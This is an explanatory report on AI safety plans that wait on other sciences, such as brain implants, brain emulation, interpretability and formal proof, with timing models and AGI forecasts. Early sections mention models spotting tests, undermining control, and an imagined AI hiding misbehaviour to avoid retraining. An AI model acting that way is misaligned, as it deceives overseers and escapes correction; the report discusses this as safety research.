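# AI safety plans that depend on another science maturing first

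## What does it mean for a safety plan to wait on another science?

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or systems acting against the wishes of the people who run them. Most of their research is on how to train AI systems and then test and monitor them. A smaller number of plans depend on progress in another field. Their backers hope to make advanced AI safe with brain implants, computer copies of human brains, a complete understanding of how neural networks work internally, or mathematical proof. Each of these fields has produced results, but none has yet produced what the safety plan needs.

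Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work. Alignment matters more as systems approach AGI, because a more capable system does more damage when it pursues the wrong thing. A chatbot that misreads an instruction may waste someone's afternoon, but a system that can do the work of a whole research laboratory, with access to money and computers, might do irreversible harm.

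### Why present methods may not be enough

Developers train a neural network, a program with very many adjustable numerical settings, by changing those settings until the outputs score well on some measure. Because they don't write the network's behaviour line by line, they have to infer what it has learned from how it behaves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two ways training can go wrong. The score may be a poor measure of the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing the people who judged them, but no better at answering correctly. The network may also learn the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

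Testing catches such failures if the tests resemble the conditions in which the system will later work. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) regard this dependence as the weak point of all empirical safety testing. A driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only on the same kind of road. If human drivers get used to driverless cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the old figure may no longer hold. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

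Unlike a car, a capable enough AI model can recognise that it is being tested, which makes testing harder. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use. That July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, described behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge to safety testing. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so human operators may struggle to check that oversight.

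More training against bad behaviour may not help. The essay *Returning to ARC* illustrates this with an imagined AI that has learned to avoid penalties. Because its developers would try to notice bad behaviour, regain control and retrain it, the AI has an incentive to stop them from noticing. The essay concedes that scaling up current training might not produce such an AI.

Experts disagree about how worrying this is. Some think that AI systems will never acquire the capabilities needed to escape human control, or that monitoring will expose dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider human extinction plausible. Bengio and colleagues call alignment an open scientific problem and say it is unclear whether existing lines of research will be enough.

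The usual response to that uncertainty is defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that if one fails, the others still hold. Casper and Mindermann organise their whole agenda this way, from risk assessment and safer development, through control of deployed systems, to preparing society for the failures that get through. People who look to another science for safety start from the same uncertainty but want a stronger solution, a single advance that would either settle whether a powerful system is safe or put more capable people in charge of it.

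### Depending on a science and benefiting from it

Engineering history shows why waiting on another science is attractive. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. In that sense, bridge safety waited on a science, but engineers kept building bridges in the meantime and could learn from the ones that fell. AI developers cannot learn this way if a single failure could be irreversible.

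A prerequisite science is a field that must mature before a given safety plan can work. A plan depends on another science if its main claim would not hold without further progress in that field. If a lack of progress would only make the plan slower, more expensive or somewhat less certain, the plan benefits from the science but does not depend on it. Nearly every technical plan benefits from progress in other fields in this way.

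A safety plan can use mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally and how, as one safeguard among several, or it can depend on it to proceed. Bengio and colleagues list interpretability among several lines of work on misaligned systems, alongside using some AI systems to oversee others and monitoring the intermediate reasoning that models write out. A developer who followed that list would lose one of several safeguards if interpretability stalled. Another developer might promise to release a powerful model only after it has used interpretability to identify all of the model's goals. If interpretability stalled, that developer would have to either hold the model back indefinitely or release it without the promised assurance.

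Whether a plan has to wait on another science therefore depends on what its proponents claim, and they can change the claim while still working on that science. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes such a change in Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer models completely, then turned to work that it could validate on today's models and connect to concrete safety goals. It still does interpretability research, but it no longer needs complete understanding to succeed.

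Proposals to use brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both) divide in the same way. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav distinguishes proposals to enhance human thinking and to merge people with AI systems from the more modest idea of using brain recordings as extra data about what people value. If the devices never improved, an AI developer who wanted such data could still rely on speech and behaviour, but someone who planned to keep humanity in charge by merging it with machines could not carry out the plan.

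Some plans depend on more than one science. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want AI to write software together with a proof that the software meets its requirements. Their plan needs automated theorem proving far beyond what existed in 2023, and a way to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code. They look partly to mechanistic interpretability for the second. A plan that needs two sciences can be no more likely to succeed than the less likely of the two is to mature.

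A plan's fallback is what it still offers, or what its backers do instead, if the prerequisite science is late. If the plan only benefits from that science, the rest of its work can continue as the fallback, but if it depends on the science, someone has to provide a separate fallback.

### The four cases

One plan is to enhance people, or connect them to machines, because they may otherwise be too slow or too limited to supervise the AI they have built. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* gives two aims for enhancement: to stay ahead of AI, and to make people better at solving the alignment problem. The prerequisite sciences are brain-computer interfaces and other means of raising human ability, which would provide more capable overseers and researchers, or a much faster link between a person and an AI. Grill (2026) reports in a roadmap for the *Journal of Neural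 Engineering* that only tens of people have implants that record from single neurons.

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Anna Salamon called emulations more of a known quantity than AI, since they would share human values. Salamon did not expect a world of emulations to last, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones. The hope is that they would also design it more carefully.

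Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compares the goal of complete interpretability to a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Developers could then look for a hidden aim directly, without having to provoke the behaviour that would expose it. If the scan left out nothing important, this would be a more direct way than any improvement in the tests to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested.

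The last case is formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system has a precisely stated property. Dalrymple and colleagues divide the task into three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a safety specification stating which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. A proof would cover even inputs that no tester has thought of. Engineers have verified some software this way, with great effort, but nothing like a general-purpose AI acting in the open world.

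### Where the proposals came from

The emulation plan began as a question about neuroscience and computing. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a roadmap that grew from a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They gave several reasons for interest in emulation: a test bed for brain research, the economic effects of copyable brains, the prospect of "digital immortality", and insight into old problems about mind and identity. They did not list safer AI as a reason. They did compare emulation with AI, and thought emulation was the better defined goal because nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

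Salamon's talk, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, presented emulation as a possible step towards safe AGI. Interest grew again as forecasters expected AGI sooner. In 2023 the Foresight Institute, which funds work in this area, held a workshop on whether researchers could speed up emulation enough for it to arrive before unaligned AGI. That strategy is an example of differential technological development, the attempt to advance protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Sixty experts attended a second workshop in Berkeley in May 2024. The institute's resulting report described brain implants as an expensive, slow and high-risk route to alignment.

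Elon Musk did much to bring brain implants into the debate. At the 2016 Code Conference in California, he argued that at the current rate of progress AI would leave humans behind "by a lot" (Nautilus, *Will This “Neural Lace” Brain Implant Help Us Compete with AI?*, 2016). He worried that people would become something like house cats to their machines. According to ScienceAlert's account of the same talk, he proposed adding a digital layer to the brain that would work with the cortex much as the cortex works with the older limbic system. He later presented Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, as an aid to alignment. When niplav looked for a written account of how such devices would make AI go well, he found none that explained it in enough detail.

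Mechanistic interpretability developed within AI research and grew quickly. In September 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro still called it a very small field and included a photograph of its largest conference so far to show how few people came. Amodei later wrote that recent advances might make it possible to understand AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. On this view, the science has to mature before AI reaches that point. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) described an awkward moment for the field, with success stories multiplying while responses from outside ranged from scepticism to dismissal.

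Computer scientists have used formal verification to prove properties of hardware and software since the 1980s. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that society should run powerful AI only as code that carries a proof of its own compliance. They argued that fine-tuning a model towards human preferences is valuable but cannot protect against people who use an openly available model maliciously. Their paper's subtitle calls proof "the only path to controllable AGI", though they admitted that some of the components did not yet exist. In May 2024, they published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with 15 others, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* widened the idea to include bounds on the probability of harm where a full proof isn't achievable.

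### Three questions for every plan

Salamon asked separately whether emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer and whether anyone could make emulation come first, and was less certain about the second. These questions of usefulness and timing are worth asking separately about all four plans, along with a third question about failure.

**Will the science be ready in time?** The science has to work on the AI systems that matter before dangerously capable AI arrives. Both dates are uncertain, and the science may not work on those systems until well after its first laboratory success. Sometimes a plan needs advanced AI to complete the science it depends on. Tegmark and Omohundro consider having AI systems convert their own learned knowledge into verifiable code, but concede that this may require AGI-level AI, by which time it could be too late.

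A safety plan can fail even if the science it depends on matures in time. A proof of safety can be correct and still not cover a harm that nobody wrote into the specification. A brain implant could reach the market years before AGI and make everyone faster at building AI, including the people who take the fewest precautions.

The four plans differ a good deal in what remains useful if the science they depend on is late. Developers who only partly understand a network can still look for some warning signs, whereas a half-finished emulation of a researcher's brain cannot do any research.

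## How can the odds of arriving in time be estimated?

A plan that depends on another science succeeds only if several things all go right. The science has to be in working use before dangerously capable AI arrives, it has to make that AI safe, and the developers who build the most powerful systems have to adopt it. The chance of success is therefore a product:

*P(success) = P(in time) × P(works, if in time) × P(adopted, if in time and working)*

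The timing factor has to allow for deployment lag, the time between a scientific result and its successful use on the AI systems that matter. For instance, researchers might learn to interpret a small neural network completely and still need two years to do the same for the largest ones.

The other two factors are conditional because timing affects them. If a science matures a month before dangerous AI arrives, nobody has time to find its mistakes, and a developer who fears losing a race has more reason to skip a slow or costly safeguard. An estimate of adoption that assumes calmer conditions will therefore be too high. Even without that error, the overall odds can be low when every step looks plausible, because three factors of 50 per cent multiply to one chance in eight.

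### A worked example

The simplest model of timing gives each event a constant chance of happening per year, however long people have already waited. Let *s* be the yearly rate for the science and *a* the yearly rate for dangerous AI. A rate of 0.05 means an average wait of 20 years, and a rate of 0.2 means an average wait of five. The chance that the science comes first is its share of the combined rate, *s*/(*s* + *a*). Dangerous AI must then stay away for the *D* years of deployment lag, which has probability e^(−*aD*). Together:

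*P(in time) = s/(s + a) × e^(−aD)*

To illustrate with invented numbers, if *s* = 0.05, *a* = 0.2 and *D* = 2, the science comes first 20 per cent of the time, and in 67 per cent of those cases AI does not arrive during the lag. The chance that the science is ready in time is therefore 13 per cent. If it then has a 50 per cent chance of working and a 50 per cent chance of being adopted, the plan has about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding.

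This version treats the science as a single breakthrough that could come at any time. Researchers more often have to build an instrument, collect data with it, work out what the data mean and only then make something that works. Suppose each of these four stages takes five years on average. The mean is still 20 years, but each stage now has an even chance of beating AI, 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2), and all four must do so. The chance that they all do is (1/2)^4, or about 6 per cent, and the lag lowers it to about 4 per cent.

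If the AI rate is halved to 0.1, dangerous AI takes ten years on average to arrive. The odds of arriving in time then double for the single breakthrough and nearly quadruple for the four stages.

| Science (20 years on average) | Average wait for AI | In time | In time, works and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | 5 years | 13% | 3.4% |
| One breakthrough | 10 years | 27% | 6.8% |
| Four stages | 5 years | 4% | 1.0% |
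| Four stages | 10 years | 16% | 4.0% |

If a science is expected to mature too late, needing several successive stages lowers its odds of arriving in time, because fast stages tend to be offset by slow ones. A single breakthrough with a mean of 20 years has a 22 per cent chance of coming within five. Four stages with the same total mean have a 2 per cent chance of finishing by then, because all four would have to go unusually fast. If the science were certain to arrive in exactly 20 years, its odds of being in time would fall to about 1 per cent.

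Needing two sciences at once has a similar effect. If each matures at the single-breakthrough rate and researchers pursue them side by side, the chance that both are ready in time is about 4 per cent.

### Why the median dates mislead

Comparing the two median dates, the years by which each event is as likely as not to have happened, can make a plan look hopeless when it still has a chance. In the single-breakthrough example, the median wait is three and a half years for dangerous AI and 14 years for the science, but the plan has a 13 per cent chance of being in time.

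Nearly half of that 13 per cent comes from the one case in seven in which AI takes more than ten years. In the four-stage version, those cases account for 86 per cent of the chance. The odds therefore depend mostly on how likely AI is to come much later than expected and how likely the science is to come much sooner. These probabilities lie in the tails of the two forecasts, so a forecast that gives only a median omits most of the information the calculation needs.

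The formula also treats the two dates as independent, which they are not. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) traces which technologies contribute to AGI built from the ground up and which to whole brain emulation. Both need better computing hardware, and AI research helps neuroscience. Cheaper chips would bring both dates nearer, and a collapse in chip production would push both back. If AI arrives late, the science is therefore less likely to be ready than the formula suggests, because whatever delayed AI may have delayed the science too.

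Shared progress also makes the deployment lag matter more. If both rates in the first example doubled, to 0.1 for the science and 0.4 for AI, the science would still come first one time in five. But AI would be more likely to arrive during the two-year lag, so the chance of being in time would fall from 13 to 9 per cent. Faster research does not necessarily shorten the lag, because surgeons still have to run trials of an implant and developers have to agree to use a new method.

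Sometimes progress in the science brings dangerous AI sooner. Neuroscience that helps people emulate a brain also helps them build AI loosely based on the brain's design. Eth, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considered this the least safe of the main routes to AGI. The rates of progress in the science and in AI can change, since AI may speed up the science and governments may slow AI down.

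### When forecasters expect AGI

A value for *a* has to come from a capability timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. By late 2026, several prominent forecasters gave timelines of a few years, though for different levels of ability.

As of October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who founded the company that became Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a demanding test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

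In November 2026 Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task most people can do, which is an easier standard because it need not include anything like Einstein's work.

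The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines narrower milestones instead of using the word AGI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The update gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

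Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, said in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, there would be superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. This is the closest of these forecasts to what the formula needs because it describes the danger more directly. A safety plan has to be working by the time AI becomes dangerous, which could be before or after AI matches people at every kind of thinking.

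Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The difference depends on whether AI systems can keep improving AI research for long without more computing hardware. Erdil gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of such runaway improvement within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 per cent.

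Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that advanced AI will arrive in a single event. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he takes the idea of self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument is about how fast the economy changes, but a system could be able to do serious harm well before most employers have found a use for it.

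The choice among these forecasts changes the odds more than most disagreements about the science itself would. For the single breakthrough with a 20-year mean and a two-year lag, the chance of being in time is under 1 per cent on Legg's provisional estimate of 65 per cent, about 5 per cent on Christiano's forecast, about 9 per cent on Hassabis's and about 45 per cent on Erdil's. This calculation uses a constant yearly rate for each forecast and takes each forecaster's milestone as the arrival of dangerous AI.

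The forecasts have also changed quickly. Earlier in 2026, Hassabis had said three to five years, although news outlets report different figures. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano and Erdil, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he had recently thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

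*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes a similar shift. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when software engineering will be automated moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues all thought it likely in 2027.

Agreement among these people is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them were reacting to the same report. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues called that report the biggest influence on their new forecast, and Patel also cited it.

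Lifland and colleagues had also given too low a probability to rapid acceleration. They calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, but less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4 per cent.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

It is harder to forecast when the prerequisite sciences will mature than when advanced AI will arrive, because those sciences may need decades. Several researchers have checked the accuracy of old technology forecasts.

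*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones. It counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be three years out. The study was part of a project for the US Department of Defense that verified 310 forecasts in its first round and 1,055 in a 2012 extension, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

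Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much more encouraging result. They took 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020, made in the 1990s in sources that included a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored how far each had come true, with partial credit allowed, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

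Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent comes from different definitions of success. Kott and Perconti counted a predicted technology as a success if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, was selling it or was using it experimentally. A technology that arrived ten years early passed, whereas Fye and colleagues would have failed it for missing the date. Kott and Perconti also removed the original writers' caveats and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. A safety plan can accept an early arrival, but it needs more than an experimental system somewhere in the world.

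*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is the largest check of forecasts for ten or more years ahead, and it uses the same 30 per cent rule. Mullins could verify 435 forecasts, from documents published between 1964 and 2000. Of these, 128 concerned technology, and 37 per cent of those succeeded. This time the success rate did not fall with distance, staying between 33 and 36 per cent whether the forecast was for ten years ahead or more than 20. But the rule allows a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years, and if dangerous AI is five years away, an error that large could determine whether the science matures in time.

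Forecasters who extended a measured trend did best in this sample, at 48 per cent, and those who relied on expert opinion did worst among the methods with a reasonable number of forecasts, at 16 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, but it fits Fye and colleagues' finding that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A neuroscientist's confidence that emulation is possible may therefore be well founded and still be little help in estimating which decade it will arrive.

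Experts can also be right about the direction of research but wrong about its completion. Japan's government has regularly surveyed specialists about developments over the next 30 years, and *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports how many had been realised 20 years after each survey. Of the topics in the first survey, from 1970, 28 per cent had been fully realised. Of those in the fifth, from 1991, 10 per cent had been fully realised and another 58 per cent partly realised. A safety plan that depends on a science may gain almost nothing if that science is only partly realised.

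Overconfidence is a recurring problem in technology forecasting. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight experts score the list, and they judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that Kahn and Wiener had been hugely overconfident, because they had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates.

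Luke Muehlhauser looked for better evidence and commissioned the study by Mullins, but none of it impressed him. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he pointed out that old forecasts are often too vague to score and seldom include a probability. There is also usually no simple baseline for comparison, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. His objections are fair, and neither 14 nor 37 per cent can be treated as the chance that any particular science arrives on schedule. The studies still give good reason to spread a forecast over decades rather than years.

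Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so their results do not justify a standard correction, such as adding ten years to every date.

Recent forecasts of AI have been less balanced. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions), AI researchers and the public had nearly all underestimated the pace of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Company leaders slightly overestimated the pace, and what they expected within six months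 tended to take six to 18 months.

The forecasting record covers only eighteen months, during which AI progress sped up. But if forecasters keep underestimating AI while overestimating and underestimating other technologies equally, estimates of the chance that the science will mature in time will be too high.

### Signs that a science is close

Because forecast dates are so unreliable, the present state of a science may be a better guide than predictions of when it will finish. An agreed measure of progress is one useful sign. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct, against less than 50 per cent in every other field. Albright suggested that this was because steady trends in capability and cost were already visible in 1967, and forecasters could extend them. Where researchers do not agree on what to measure, forecasters have no trend to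 extend, and *s* is little more than a guess.

One such measure for AI is METR's estimate of how long a software task an AI system can complete. Kokotajlo and colleagues rely heavily on it and consider it the best single piece of evidence about when coding will be automated. These measures can be misread, though. Todd attributes some of his errors to treating a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 per cent as small, when it represented as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Someone making the same mistake could think a safety science had stalled when it was advancing steadily.

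A full success on a small case is stronger evidence than a series of partial successes on a large one. Kott and Perconti noted that a technology forecast may refer to a component, to a complete system or to what that system lets its user do. A better component completes one stage and leaves the others untested. Researchers who make the whole system work once, even at a tiny scale, show that every stage is possible and that the stages fit together. In the worked example, a science with one five-year stage left has about a one in three chance of arriving in time, compared with 4 per cent for one with all four stages left.

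Once researchers have succeeded on a small version of a task, the remaining problem is scale, and nobody can estimate a date without knowing what the full version would cost. Suppose the full task is a million times larger and the cost per unit halves every two years. On a constant budget, researchers could afford the full task after about 40 years. With a thousand times the budget, they could afford it after about 20. If nobody knows whether the cost grows in proportion to size or much faster, the small success shows that the science can work but gives almost no information about when.

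Activity in a field is a weaker sign than any of these that a technology will arrive in time. Kott and Perconti counted 72 of their 81 forecasts as correct in the sense that they pointed to research that was advancing and still attracting investment. But at least six of those 72 scored below one half on whether the technology had arrived, so a safety plan that depended on one of those technologies would still have been waiting for it.

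## Could people be enhanced or connected to machines in time to keep AI safe?

Brain-computer interfaces already let a few paralysed people speak, type and move a cursor. Following the philosopher Robert Long, niplav distinguishes three uses for better devices: enhancing human thought, merging people with AI and supplying brain recordings for training AI. Genetic enhancement is another way to produce more capable people and needs no device, but the people it enhances have to grow up first.

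### What implants can do now

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement.

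Software then decodes the pulses. During calibration, the person tries to make known movements, and a statistical model learns which patterns of pulses go with which movement. The model can then turn new patterns into cursor commands. Speech implants work in much the same way, but their electrodes sit in areas that control the mouth and tongue, and a language model helps pick the likely words. In both cases the software decodes attempts to move and does not have general access to the person's thoughts.

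Writing to the brain means passing a current through an electrode so that nearby neurons fire. Neuralink's planned second product, Blindsight, would do this in the visual cortex to give blind people some sight, though Musk expects the picture to be coarse at first. A flash of light is simple to write because scientists know roughly which part of the visual cortex corresponds to which part of the visual field, but they have no such map for a sentence or an argument.

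Brain implants have helped some patients communicate. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He used a speech implant independently every day for two years and works full time. In September 2026, the company Paradromics announced that the first person with its Connexus implant had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone, choosing her own words.

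Neuralink had implanted its device in more than 30 people by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start a trial called LINK. The company calls LINK the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States, meaning the late-stage study on which a company bases its request to sell a device. The approval in the title of Dent's 26 November 2026 report, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, is only for the trial. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the device remains experimental and that even a successful trial would not automatically allow Neuralink to sell it. The company has not announced how many people will take part or when the trial will end.

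These devices record from very few neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from 2024, Musk said that 10 to 15 per cent of them were providing signals for Arbaugh, the first patient, and about 400 for the second. As a reasonable rule of thumb, each working electrode records one neuron, so the implants were recording from roughly 100 to 400 of the brain's 86 billion or so neurons.

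Researchers also measure how fast a person can send information, in bits per second. Someone who correctly picks one of 1,024 equally likely targets on a screen every second sends ten bits per second, because 1,024 is two multiplied by itself ten times. Neuralink reported in May 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second, well above the previous record of 4.6 for a brain implant, and that its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Ordinary speech carries roughly 39 bits per second.

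### How long would a thousandfold increase take?

In the same interview, Musk predicted that Neuralink would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and "maybe" a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years. Going from 8 bits per second to a megabit per second is a 125,000-fold increase, or about 17 doublings. To get there by 2029, the rate would have to double about every three and a half months.

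The historical trend is much slower. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* tracks how many neurons researchers have recorded at once with electrodes, and the number has doubled about every seven years for five decades. At that pace, going from an implant that records a few hundred neurons today to one that records a few hundred thousand would take ten doublings, or about 70 years, which is sometime in the 2090s.

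The seven-year figure comes from Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording's 2011 survey of published recordings. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) considers the figure important because growth on that scale changes the kind of data neuroscientists have to analyse. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (2013) reports that recordings with arrays of electrodes had reached about 250 neurons.

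The blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) disputes the seven-year doubling time. It argues that recent progress has been faster, with a doubling time of perhaps three and a half years for electrodes and two years for imaging with light. At those rates, a thousandfold increase would take 35 years with electrodes or 20 with imaging. Stevenson reran the analysis with slightly different models and found longer doubling times. The imaging figures are also less relevant to people. Researchers have used light to record about 100,000 neurons at once in young zebrafish, which are transparent, but light scatters in human brain tissue and cannot reach far below the surface.

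These rates all describe the best laboratory recordings, many of them in animals, and a device for people would then need years of trials. Even at the optimistic rates, a thousandfold increase would come in the 2040s or later, which is too late on most AI forecasts that now get attention. Extending a measured trend has been one of the better ways to forecast technology, so a plan that depends on a much faster increase needs a specific reason to expect one. Neuralink's funding and surgical robot might be such a reason, although the trend already includes several generations of better equipment.

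The number of neurons an implant records is an imperfect guide to its usefulness, however. The successful speech implant has only 256 electrodes, and much of its accuracy comes from better decoding. Neighbouring neurons also carry overlapping signals, so recording a thousand times as many would yield less than a thousand times as much information.

The speed of human thought may also set a limit that no electrode can remove. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube against the clock. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of it. If Zheng and Meister are right, a megabit link would carry much neural activity but very little more of what the person means to say,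 which is why they suggested that Musk could just use a telephone.

### Ultrasound instead of electrodes

Recording without electrodes could break from the electrode trend. Electrodes damage tissue, and some researchers call the ratio of cells damaged to cells recorded the "butcher number." Participants in the January 2023 workshop on neurotechnology and alignment considered present ratios too high for whole-brain recording and saw more promise in light and ultrasound.

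Merge Labs, a company founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI and five others, is trying to connect brains to machines with ultrasound. The company raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Electrodes in the most aggressive current designs go a few millimetres into the brain, but ultrasound can travel many centimetres through tissue and still resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre. Merge also wants to add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. The first device might rest on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might sit entirely outside the head.

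Ultrasound detects the increase in blood that follows neurons firing, not the firing itself. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) puts the resulting delay at one to two seconds. In *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface* (Griggs, Norman and colleagues, 2023), a team that included two of Merge's founders used ultrasound to work out which movement a monkey was planning and act on it in real time. The system took images twice a second and used a 1.5-second window for each decision. A perfect choice among eight directions carries three bits, so even an error-free decoder could not exceed two bits per second at that pace, a quarter of what Arbaugh achieved in 2024.

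The skull is a second obstacle, because it weakens and distorts ultrasound by a different amount in each person. Yin and Tu (2026), in *Ultrasound Brain–Computer Interfaces for Transcranial Closed-Loop Neuromodulation*, report that human studies mapping brain activity during a task have all relied on surgery to replace a piece of skull with a material that lets sound through. Nobody has yet decoded a task through an intact adult skull. Edelman, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, also say this use of ultrasound is in its infancy, though they expect human applications. Yin and Tu expect ultrasound to be most useful for treating the brain, for example after a stroke, and doubt that it will replace existing devices for sending commands quickly.

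Merge's proteins are meant to overcome the first of these problems by reporting more directly what a neuron is doing. But neurons would have to make the proteins, which probably means gene therapy. According to Core Memory, no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Making enough of the therapy for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

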